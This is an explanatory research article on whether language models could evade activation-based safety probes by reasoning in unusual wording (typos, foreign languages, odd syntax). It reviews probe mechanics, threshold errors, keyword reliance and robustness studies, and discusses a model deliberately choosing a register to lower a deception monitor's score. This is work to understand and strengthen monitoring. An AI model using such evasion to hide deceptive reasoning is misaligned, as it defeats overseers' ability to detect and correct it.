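# Could a Model Evade Activation Monitors by Writing Its Reasoning in Unusual Language?

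## What would have to be true for unusual wording to defeat an activation monitor?

An activation monitor is a small program that reads a language model's internal numbers while the model runs. It raises an alarm when those numbers resemble ones that accompanied deception, harmful intent or other unwanted behaviour in earlier examples. Developers run these monitors alongside older ones that read only the text a model produces. Both serve monitorability, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can work out, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is behaving as intended.

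Developers mostly train activation monitors on ordinary text, but models can also write in another language, in clipped notes without grammar, or in misspelt or noisy strings. The text a model writes affects its later activations, so reasoning in unusual enough wording might produce activations unlike any in the monitor's training examples. The monitor might then miss reasoning it should flag.

### Tokens, layers and activations

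A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector, partly using information from the vectors of earlier tokens. These intermediate vectors are called activations. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that people cannot easily decode activations. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta that appears in much of this research, has 80 layers and computes 8,192 numbers per token at each one.

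Many recent models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Each token becomes input for the next step, so the wording of the reasoning can affect activations both at the reasoning tokens and at the later answer tokens, whose vectors depend on all the tokens before them.

### From labelled examples to an alarm

The commonest activation monitor is a linear probe. To build one, researchers collect texts with labels, say 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest, run the language model over them and record the activations at one fixed layer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use a layer from the middle of the model. Write h for the activation at one token. The probe consists of a weight vector w, as long as h, and a single number b, and its score is

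score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies each number in h by the matching weight and adds up the results. The function σ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until the deceptive examples score near 1 and the honest ones near 0. It heavily penalizes confident wrong scores.

The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies. The score doesn't depend on why the activation lies there, so if a change of language or spelling shifts activations along w, the score changes just as it would for a change in honesty.

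A reply of n tokens gives n activations, so the probe needs a rule for pooling them into one score. The simplest rule takes the mean of w·h over all tokens. Others take the highest value or a weighted average, which helps when a mean would dilute one harmful passage in a long harmless text. The choice of tokens to pool matters as much as the rule. If a probe pools only the tokens of the final answer, it doesn't score the chain of thought, so unusual wording there can change the score only through its effect on the answer.

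The developer sets a threshold τ and flags every reply that scores above it. Developers usually choose τ by running the probe on a large set of harmless replies and finding the value that only 1% of them exceed. This 1% false-positive rate means 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless replies. If there were also 100 deceptive replies and the probe caught 95 of them, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Developers therefore keep thresholds high, so even a small drop in scores can cause the monitor to miss deceptive replies.

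### The Apollo deception probe

The best-known deception probe comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They built it for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the version of Llama that Meta tuned to follow instructions, and tried two training sets. One consisted of responses to simple roleplaying scenarios. The other used contrasting instructions. They put an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive before short factual statements, cut the last five words off each statement, and trained the probe on the activations of the last five tokens that remained.

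They then tested the probes in settings very different from these exercises, where Llama concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Each probe averaged its scores over the tokens in a reply. They set the threshold for flagging a reply using Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests and replies unrelated to deception.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported two measures of their probe's performance. The first is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random deceptive reply above a random honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across their test sets. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the replies, so it involves no threshold. The second is the catch rate at a chosen threshold. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

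In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe at the AI Security Institute and could reproduce its published performance only by copying what looked like a mistake in the released code. The original paper describes averaging the scores within each harmless reply and setting the threshold so that 1% of replies exceeded it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the harmless replies and took the 99th percentile of their scores. With the threshold set as the original paper described, the catch rate on the Roleplaying test set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

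A toy case shows how pooling can go wrong. Suppose that of 100 harmless replies, 98 have 500 tokens each and score low, while two have five tokens each and score high. The short replies supply only 10 of the 49,010 tokens, so they barely affect the pool's 99th percentile. A threshold set there would flag both of them, which is 2% of the replies. Short replies may have caused the error in Apollo's case, but that is a guess. We can tell from the numbers that the released threshold was too low, because a given probe's catch rate can fall only if the threshold rises.

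The corrected catch rate of 73.2% is for Roleplaying alone, so it does not replace the published range of 95–99%, which covers the paper's test sets together. But every set used the same threshold, so a stricter one can only lower the other catch rates or leave them unchanged. The AUROC figures stand, because moving a threshold does not change the ranking. The probe could still tell the two kinds of reply apart about as well as its makers thought, but correcting the misplaced threshold removed almost a quarter of the catches on Roleplaying, with no change to the text.

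The probe in Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) gave Alpaca replies far lower scores than other honest text. The paper concludes from this that the probe may partly respond to "deception-related" text, whether or not the reply deceives. The probe also sometimes fired on honest confessions of earlier deception. A probe that responds to the subject matter of a text might also respond to its wording.

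### Why developers monitor activations at all

Laboratories now run probes on live systems. Google has deployed them in Gemini to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks, and *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a monthly review of papers, reports that Anthropic published a very similar design in the same month. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "Layer 0" of OpenAI's internal monitoring, beneath a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and finally people.

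Activation monitors are appealing partly because the model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds very little computation, and partly because activations are thought to be harder to fake than text. A model can write a harmless sentence while it prepares a harmful action, but the computation that produces the action has to represent it somewhere. Some evidence supports this. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 conference paper, found that simple probes held up better under adversarial pressure than classifiers that read text, and made different mistakes. More recently, *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reported that probes on the reasoning tokens kept a high catch rate after models had learned to write reasoning that fooled a text monitor. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, adds that the matter is urgent because newer models do more of their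 thinking without writing it down, so monitors that read text may have less to go on.

Other evidence, however, shows that some of a probe's accuracy can come from text that gives the behaviour away. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Removing that text, such as a telltale instruction or a passage of reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without ever putting it into words. On those models, the sandbagging probe scored 0.51, about chance, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test.

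These findings are compatible. Activations can hold information that the text doesn't reveal, and a probe trained on cases where the text revealed the answer can still have learned mostly from the text. Neither study settles how strange wording would affect a probe, and the disguised reasoning in *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* looked benign rather than odd.

### Register and self-induced shift

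A register is the language, syntax, spelling, style or degree of noise in which something is written. "The test checks only the last digit, so I can hard-code it" has the same content in Finnish, in terse notes or with half the vowels missing. The worry is that a model could evade an activation monitor by changing the register while keeping the content the same. If the model stops planning something harmful when it switches language, the monitor should give a lower score.

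A distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds, including covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct boundary between the classes doesn't, and concept shift, where the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change. Writing in a new register is a covariate shift at the level of text, because rewording a lie doesn't change whether it is a lie.

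A self-induced shift is a distribution shift that the monitored model causes through its own writing, whether or not it intends to. This can happen because the model writes the text whose activations the probe reads. Distribution shifts usually have an outside cause, as when a car's camera meets fog.

An earlier form of this idea appears in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which coined the phrase "auto-induced distributional shift" for an algorithm that changes the distribution of its own inputs. For example, the items a content recommender displays can alter people's tastes or drive some users away, which changes its later audience. The paper distinguished this shift from an incentive to exploit it, since a recommender can change its audience as a side effect and gain nothing by it. In the paper's experiments, changes to the learning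 algorithm could reveal a hidden incentive. Strong meta-learners, in which an outer training process tunes how an inner one learns, raised their measured performance by changing their own inputs.

Shifts of this sort appeared early in language models that had no incentive to produce them. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes models trained to summarise passages of a book and then summarise the summaries. Each model had trained on summaries from a different model, so when it had to work from its own, the inputs differed from its training data. The mismatch grew worse higher up the tree of summaries. The paper does not systematically measure how much this harmed the results.

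### Accident, selection and choice

An odd register in a model's reasoning could have any of three origins. They call for different evidence, and people often run them together.

Unusual wording could arise by accident. Training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't constrain the wording of the reasoning, which may drift into shorthand or a mixture of languages. Because this drift has no connection with the monitor, it could lower a probe's scores or raise them, and it would probably appear as much in harmless reasoning as in harmful reasoning.

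Training could also favour unusual wording because it sets off fewer alarms. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe fires, or repeatedly keeps whichever version sets off the fewest alarms. Wording that happens to lower the probe's score then becomes more common, much as the meta-learners of Krueger and colleagues came to benefit from shifting their inputs. The model needs no information about the probe, because the training process itself links the wording to lower scores.

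Alternatively, the model could choose the register in order to lower the monitor's score. Here, "choose" means that the model has information about the monitor, from its instructions or training data, and that its wording varies with that information in a direction that lowers the score. Experimenters can test for this dependence. Lowering the score this way would be difficult because the model normally can't see the probe's output, so it would have to predict how a given phrasing shifts its own activations along the probe's direction.

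Experiments can in principle distinguish these origins. If the model chose the register deliberately, the register should fade when experimenters remove the information about the monitor. If training selected it, it should survive that change but be missing from an otherwise identical model trained without the monitor. If it arose by accident, it should appear in both models. Real cases may be mixed, since a model could pick up a shorthand by accident and later use it on purpose.

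### The four conditions

For unusual wording to defeat an activation monitor in the full sense, four things would have to hold together.

The unusual register has to make the probe less effective on the same content, which can happen in two ways. Suppose the probe's raw scores for harmless and deceptive replies follow bell curves of the same width, with centres four standard deviations apart. A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate then catches about 95% of the deceptive replies. If a new register lowers every score by one standard deviation, the catch rate falls to about 75%. This is a calibration failure, because the two groups are still equally far apart, AUROC stays at 0.998, and a new threshold restores the 95% catch rate. If the register lowers only the deceptive replies' scores by that amount, the catch rate also falls to about 75%, but the curves now overlap more, and no threshold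 can catch 95% without flagging about 9% of harmless replies. This is a loss of separability, and fixing it requires a better probe. AUROC falls only to 0.983 in this second case, so a study that reports AUROC alone can make a serious loss look trivial.

The model must also be able to reason well while writing in the unusual register. A model that cannot do arithmetic in that register would struggle to use it to plan anything difficult. How much this protects the defender depends on the task and on how much the model relies on its written reasoning. If the model solves most of a problem internally, writing its reasoning poorly will hurt its performance less.

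The model would also have to use the unusual wording because it lowers the monitor's score, whether training selected for that or the model chose it. Wording that is unusual by accident shows up in ordinary harmless traffic, where a developer can collect samples and reset the monitor's threshold. But wording tied to the monitor could appear mainly when it prevents an alarm, which would leave few examples in harmless traffic to learn from.

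Last, the register has to work despite the defender's countermeasures and avoid attracting attention. A developer can train the probe on more varied text, set separate thresholds for separate languages, or send the reply to a second monitor of a different kind. A sudden switch to reasoning in broken syntax is also conspicuous, and the further a register is from ordinary text, the easier it should be to notice. That distance also makes the register more likely to disrupt the probe and to reduce the model's accuracy, so a register that satisfies one condition well may fail another.

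Monitoring suffers well before all four conditions hold. Unusual wording only has to weaken the probe while leaving the model able to reason, even if the wording arose by accident. In the bell-curve example, the probe then misses 25 cases in a hundred instead of 5, but a developer who set the threshold on ordinary prose would still believe it catches 95%.

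## How does wording enter a probe's score?

The words a model writes become input to its layers, which turn them into the activations that a probe reads. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the work of each layer as an addition:

new activation = old activation + attention + MLP

The attention term brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. Because each layer adds to the vector it receives, an activation in the middle of the model mixes information about its own token with information from the text before it.

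A probe that reads a single token therefore also picks up the wording of earlier ones. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, who built nine tests for methods of analysing chains of thought, warn that this can spoil an experiment. If a test hides the start of the reasoning and includes a question about it, a probe can get the answer from later activations, which still carry information about the hidden words. Models also tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, so the register of one sentence of reasoning is likely to affect the activations of many later ones.

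However, a change in the activations that is perpendicular to w doesn't change w·h, and therefore doesn't change the score. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four models and applied them, unchanged, to versions that developers had trained further. The extra training had turned the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on the original test set changed by no more than 0.03. If the turn alone had weakened the probe, a turn of θ degrees would have left it cos θ of the separation between the classes. For the models with the largest turns, that would be 82–86%, but their probes kept 88–98%. Part of the movement was probably perpendicular to w.

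A shift in a random direction would also have little effect on the score, because with 8,192 numbers per token, typically only about one part in 90 of its length would lie along w. But a change of register may line up with w more closely. For example, if the deceptive examples in a training set are more formal than the honest ones, formality helps the probe separate them, and training will build some of it into w.

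### A toy probe

Suppose two quantities describe a passage. The first, c, is how strongly the activations represent the monitored content, such as a harmful plan. The other, r, is how far the register departs from the ordinary prose in the training data. A trained probe computes

z = 2c − r − 1, with score σ(z),

and flags any passage that scores above 0.5, which means any passage with z above 0. In ordinary prose r is 0. A harmful passage with c = 1.5 then has z = 2 and scores 0.88, while a benign one with c = 0 has z = −1 and scores 0.27. The minus sign in front of r is an assumption. In a real probe unusual wording could just as well raise the score, and the monitor would then produce false alarms.

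If the model writes the same two passages in an odd register with r = 2.5, the harmful passage drops to z = −0.5 and scores 0.38, so the monitor misses it. The benign passage's score drops to 0.03. This is a calibration failure, because the harmful passage is still three units of z above the benign one, and a threshold of 0.12 would separate them as well as 0.5 did before.

Separability falls if the unusual text shrinks c. If r stays at 0 but c drops from 1.5 to 0.3, the harmful passage has z = −0.4 and scores 0.40, close to the benign passage's 0.27. The model may represent the plan less clearly in such text, or it may represent the plan just as clearly but along a direction that training the probe on ordinary prose did not find. In the second case, a different probe could recover the plan.

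Because real passages vary, we assume that z is normally distributed around these values with a standard deviation of 1, and that the developer sets the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prose.

| | Typical harmful score | Typical benign score | AUROC | Harmful passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 75% |
| Odd register, calibration failure | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 3% |
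| Odd register, loss of separability | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 4% |

The two failures cause the monitor to miss almost the same number of harmful passages, but a developer would detect them differently. A calibration failure also lowers the scores of harmless passages, which the developer can see in everyday traffic if harmless users or harmless reasoning ever use the register. In the example of lost separability, the harmless scores don't change, so the developer would need known harmful examples in the new register to find the problem.

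The developer also can't simply lower the threshold for every passage, because the threshold that restores the 75% catch rate in the odd register would flag 57% of harmless passages in ordinary prose. The monitor therefore needs a way to identify each passage's register. Without one, AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.90 on a mixture in which half the harmful and half the harmless passages use the odd register. The calibration failure within each register then appears as a loss of separability in the pooled data.

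Published results show the same gap between how well a probe ranks prompts and how many harmful ones it catches. One probe in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.975 but caught only 65% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. This is close to the 67% expected if the scores for harmful and harmless prompts formed two bell curves of equal width with that AUROC. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), appending a content-free suffix to each prompt raised a Llama probe's AUROC from 0.898 to 0.934 but lowered its catch rate at 1% false positives.

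### Spreading the same content over more tokens

Register can also change how many tokens the content takes up, which can change the pooled score. For instance, misspelt words usually break into more tokens than correctly spelt ones.

A passage of 20 tokens might have ten with z = 2 and ten neutral ones with z = −1. The mean is 0.5, which gives a score of 0.62, and the toy monitor flags the passage. If the wording adds 20 neutral tokens, the mean falls to −0.25 and the score to 0.44, so the monitor misses it. The highest value is still 2, so a monitor that pools by the maximum still gives a score of 0.88.

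The maximum stays high only while at least one token keeps its full score. If the wording spreads the content so thinly that every token represents less of it, the maximum falls too. Using the maximum also causes more false alarms on long texts. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless text of 100 tokens sets off an alarm about 10% of the time and one of 1,000 tokens about 63% of the time. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes false alarms of this kind, in which probes gave most of their weight to a few striking words and flagged harmless talk about strategy in a game. The paper proposes looking for evidence across the whole exchange instead.

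### Tests that hold the wording still

We know the toy probe's coefficient on r, but researchers have to estimate how much of a real probe's score comes from wording. Their main tool is the hard negative, a harmless test case that resembles harmful ones in wording and form. XSTest, a public collection, pairs 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. For example, one safe prompt is about how to kill a Python process (a running program) and its unsafe counterpart is about how to kill a person, so a classifier that only counts the word "kill" can't tell them apart.

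Wang and colleagues used several versions of this method on probes for malicious prompts. They trained each probe on one collection of malicious prompts and one of ordinary instructions, using the last token's activation at the last layer. On held-out prompts from the same collections, accuracy exceeded 98% for seven models. On two new collections of malicious prompts, the probes detected between 0% and 43%. A simple classifier given only counts of words and short phrases scored 84–100% on the original collections, so a probe could have done well there without representing harm.

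They then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to "make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless rewrites from two collections, changing their form but keeping roughly the same meaning, the share flagged fell from 64–79% to 0–17%. This was an improvement, because the prompts were harmless. But a probe that stops flagging a harmless request because of its phrasing might also stop flagging a harmful one for the same reason.

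*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, calls probes of this kind "sophisticated keyword counters". When the researchers removed highly predictive words from the test prompts, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several models, far worse than chance. The probes now ranked the harmless prompt above the malicious one in more than nine pairs out of ten, so the remaining text still differed between the classes, but the probes scored that difference in the wrong direction. The experiment is strong evidence that the probes rely on particular words, but it can't fully separate words from meaning, because removing "bomb" from a request for bomb-making instructions also removes much of what makes the request harmful.

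### Matched pairs

Keeping the wording and topic similar while changing the purpose is a cleaner test. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) paired camouflaged harmful requests with harmless twins on the same topic and with similar phrasing. The probes were trained on separately collected harmful and harmless prompts, and scored each activation by its position along the line between the two groups' averages. Across five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, their AUROC was 0.996–0.999 on new prompts from these collections, but only 0.701–0.860 on 70 matched pairs. An earlier version of the paper reported 0.590–0.690 for three models on a larger set of 163 pairs.

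Within a pair, the probes did better than these figures suggest. The harmful request outscored its harmless twin in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model. The probes did worse when requests from different pairs were compared. If r in the toy probe stands for topic instead of register, it is the same for both requests in a pair and cancels when their scores are compared. But r differs from one pair to the next, so no single threshold works for all of them. With the original threshold, which Schwarz had chosen to catch 95% of harmful requests in the broad data, the probes caught 94–100% of the camouflaged requests but also blocked 69–99% of the harmless twins. Choosing a new threshold on other matched pairs still left an error rate of 23–33%.

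The same probes wrongly blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. A probe can therefore do well on one set of hard negatives and fail almost completely on another, and a developer who tested only on XSTest would have thought false alarms were under control. In a milder example, Google's probe for Gemini wrongly flagged 0.7% of general traffic but 6.71% of hard negatives, according to figures from Kramár and colleagues that Schwarz cites.

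Monitors for AI agents have a similar problem. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material an agent will read, such as a web page. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a standard probe flagged 80% of "clean twins", the same moments in the agent's work without the injection, even though its AUROC for telling attacks from their twins was a respectable 0.87. Adding such twins to another classifier's training data cut its false alarm rate on them from 59% to 17%, which indicates that much of the problem came from what the original examples let a classifier learn.

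A probe might also detect the situation a model is in but predict little about what the model will do. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) tested whether probes could predict harmful behaviour. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B identified the subject area of a prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for future behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers trained probes on one subject area and tested them on another, five of six combinations gave no improvement. They also found a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from the original but flagged none of 342 cases in which the model carried on with something unsafe. A monitor that reads reasoning as the model writes it has an easier task than these probes, which had to predict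 behaviour. But the results show that a probe can almost perfectly detect something that merely accompanies the behaviour.

### Evidence that probes read more than the text

In other experiments, activations contained information that people and text classifiers missed. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave harmful requests to open reasoning models that sometimes refuse and sometimes comply. Monitors had to predict from the chain of thought whether the final response would refuse or comply. This is hard to do from the text because a model may write that a request is illegal and then answer it anyway.

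The probe used the activation at the end of a sentence of reasoning, compressed to 50 numbers. It was scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of safe responses a monitor finds with the share of its "safe" predictions that are correct. On s1.1, a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 69–74 on three sets of requests, while the best text method on each scored 52–65. The text methods included a fine-tuned language classifier and GPT-4.1-nano. In a smaller trial, GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students also did worse than the probe. Students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they relied on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning.

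On a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on its own reasoning traces, however, the probe led by only 58 to 52 in F1, and one text classifier beat it by 0.61 to 0.54 on a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly that activations can hold an answer before the text reveals it. The researchers trained probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS 120B would choose on exam questions. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same unfinished reasoning and named an answer only if the text had settled on one. On MMLU, a set of mostly recall questions, the probes could often identify the final answer from the first steps, well before this text monitor could. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, it often gave the answer it would have reached anyway, so the probes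 had found information the model could use. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1's answer became readable from the activations at about the same rate as it emerged in the text. For GPT-OSS, the probes were still ahead of the monitor on these questions, but by less than on MMLU.

Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token and pool the whole text so far, did far better than linear probes that read one token. Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the team works, reports in its summary of *Reasoning Theater* that the best attention probe averaged 87.98% accuracy on MMLU, while the linear probes reached at most 31.85%, where guessing gives 25%. The result therefore supports activation monitoring in general much more than it supports the simplest linear probe.

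It also overstates how much was missing from the text. The monitor was instructed not to predict an answer until the model committed to one in its reasoning, so the comparison measures what the model had disclosed. A reader who knew the subject could have guessed many of the answers from the question alone.

Ivanova and colleagues made a broader comparison across nine tasks. One task was to predict whether a model was about to stop reasoning, with the correct label taken from 50 fresh continuations of the same text. They tested every method both on data similar to its training data and on unfamiliar data. On six of the nine tasks, methods that learned from labelled examples beat GPT-5.2 reading the chain of thought. On the stopping task, every probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on the unfamiliar data. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance on that data by their main measure because it almost always predicted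 that the reasoning would end.

### What the comparisons support

TF-IDF, a classifier that only counts words and gives rare ones more weight, was among the best methods in those nine tasks, alongside attention probes. It has no access to activations, so where it beats GPT-5.2, the text contained the signal and GPT-5.2 failed to use it. Outperforming a text monitor therefore doesn't show that a probe uses information beyond the text. This also weakens the case from Chan and colleagues, who did not compare their probe with a word counter trained on the same labels.

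The studies on the other side have a matching weakness. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on familiar collections, word counts did nearly as well as probes, but the words gave the answer away, so a probe had no chance to show any advantage. The informative comparison tests a probe against simple text classifiers on cases where the wording is misleading or shared by both classes. Three studies make this comparison. The third, *Structured but Silent* (2026), used 220 deliberately misleading queries to test whether probes could tell which capabilities a request called for.

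| Test | Activation probes | Best text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, Tsatsos (AUROC) | 0.88–0.93 | 0.73 |
| OR-Bench, Tsatsos (AUROC) | 0.67–0.84 | 0.64 |
| 70 matched pairs, Schwarz (AUROC) | 0.70–0.86 | 0.57 |
| Misleading queries, *Structured but Silent* (accuracy) | 60–62% | 39% |

OR-Bench, in the second row, contains both truly toxic requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, and the probes had trained only on XSTest. The probes did better in every comparison, though on OR-Bench one of them led by just 0.03. They also lost considerable accuracy when the wording was no longer a useful cue. On the misleading queries, the Llama probe fell from 94% to 60%, while the best text classifier fell from 86% to 36%. Most likely, a typical probe's score mixes content with surface cues, in proportions that depend on its training examples. The keyword studies are right that surface cues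 make up a large share of the score, but "keyword counter" is too strong a description of the probes in this table.

The content also seems to be available in the activations even when a probe uses it poorly. Schwarz fitted a different reader to requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, giving less weight to directions along which requests normally vary a lot. It reached an AUROC of 0.945–0.974 on the 70 pairs without training on any of them. Probes trained directly on matched pairs reached 0.980–0.995, but this is weaker evidence than the scores suggest, because word counters trained on the same pairs reached 0.95, so the pairs still contained clues in their wording. An automated check also found the same framing in only 72% of all the pairs Schwarz had built.

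The part of a probe's score that depends on surface wording is the obvious weak point when a model writes its reasoning in unusual language. Thresholds already transfer poorly between datasets in ordinary English. When Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The part of the score that reflects content gives some reason to expect that probes would keep some of their ranking ability, but the favourable results on reasoning come from ordinary text. Chan and colleagues inspected thousands of their chains of thought and found coherent English throughout. Hard negatives mostly keep the form and change the content, so they chiefly reveal false alarms. Measuring how many harmful passages a probe would miss requires keeping the harmful content fixed while changing its spelling, style or language.

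## Do typos, odd word order and changes of style weaken probes?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 change a text's spelling, word order or style but keep its content the same. Some train a probe on ordinary text and then test it on the altered text without retraining it. This frozen probe shows how well a monitor already in use would work on such text. Others train a new probe on the altered text and test it on more text of the same kind. Comparing the two probes helps show whether the odd wording has removed the information from the activations or only left it in a form the old probe can't detect.

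### A few typos

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how ordinary typing mistakes affect frozen probes that separate malicious user messages from benign ones. The messages came from 29 public datasets. The simplest probe was linear and read a single activation from Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the message.

The researchers added typos like those a hurried person makes, such as a wrong letter or a stray capital. They averaged 3.3 character edits per message, mostly near the end. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe's catch rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so it missed more than five times as many malicious messages. A new threshold could not restore the original catch rate without causing more false alarms. The typos had therefore made malicious and benign messages somewhat harder to separate, which was mostly not apparent from the small drop in AUROC, from 0.998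 to 0.9925.

The typos rarely changed how a model understood a request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared three models' replies to clean and misspelt prompts. It judged that both replies showed the same understanding of the request in 94.6% of the pairs, although half of the pairs involved much heavier misspelling.

To see why the scores fell, David and colleagues measured how far a typo rotates an activation. One wrong letter rotated the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer, whereas the final activations of two unrelated prompts differed by about 35 degrees. Ten tokens later, less than 15% of the rotation remained. A probe that reads only the last token is therefore much more vulnerable to a typo just before it than to one much earlier. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network at the same token did not help, as the catch rate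 still fell by 12.5 percentage points.

Probes that used more of the message were much more robust to a few typos near the end, but not always to typos throughout. The table shows the change in catch rate, in percentage points, at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Probe | A few typos near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
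| Small neural network, mean of whole message | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention, whole message | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Maximum, whole message | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Averaging over the whole message dilutes the effect of a few damaged tokens, but when half the words contain typos, the average is damaged too. Attention and maximum pooling can give more weight to the tokens that still carry a clear signal. A model that reasons in an unusual register would use unusual wording throughout the text, so the right-hand column is the better guide to that case.

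The researchers measured all of these losses, including the worst, on familiar sources of data. When they tested probes on datasets left out of training, AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, even without typos. Unfamiliar subject matter and formatting therefore hurt the ranking far more than a few spelling mistakes did.

### Probes trained on the altered text

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the activations themselves become less informative. It studies truth probes, which are meant to separate true statements from false ones, in ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The simplest of its four datasets, True-False, consists of plain statements on six topics such as cities and animals. The other three are MMLU; OpenBookQA, which requires some reasoning; and TruthfulQA, which is built around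 common misconceptions. For these three, the researchers joined each question to one of its candidate answers to make a true or false statement.

They then used software to alter the statements in five ways:

- **Typos:** one to five characters changed, added or deleted at random positions.
- **Punctuation noise:** spurious marks inserted every 25 characters, then more and more often, down to every five.
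- **"Yoda" word order:** grammatical but rare English, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- **Negation:** a true statement becomes false, and the label changes with it.
- **Translation:** a machine translation into French or Spanish.

For every altered version, the researchers trained a new linear probe and a new small three-layer neural network on the activation at the statement's last token. They also tried P(True), which doesn't use activations. For this method, they asked the model whether the statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

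A typo and an inverted sentence are hard to compare directly, so Haller and colleagues put every change on a common scale, perplexity. For a text of N tokens u₁, …, u_N, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) ),

where P is the probability the model gives each token after reading the earlier ones, and the sum runs over all N tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. One surprising token can raise it sharply in a short text. If a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8. If a typo cuts the last probability to 0.001, it becomes 11.2.

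Perplexity can stand in for unfamiliarity because training raises the probability of sequences that are common in the training data, so high-perplexity text is likely to be unlike that data. The researchers could check this with OLMo because its training data, unlike most models', is public. They counted how often short sequences from each version of True-False appeared in that data and compared the average with perplexity. The correlation was −0.69, so versions with rarer sequences tended to have higher perplexity, though the match was rough.

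On the original True-False statements, both probes and P(True) had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. All three AUROCs fell as perplexity rose. For each method, Haller and colleagues fitted a line to the AUROC and average perplexity of the different versions of the statements. The slope was −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear probe and −0.64 for P(True). The paper's appendix swaps the slopes for the two probes, but they are too close for this to matter.

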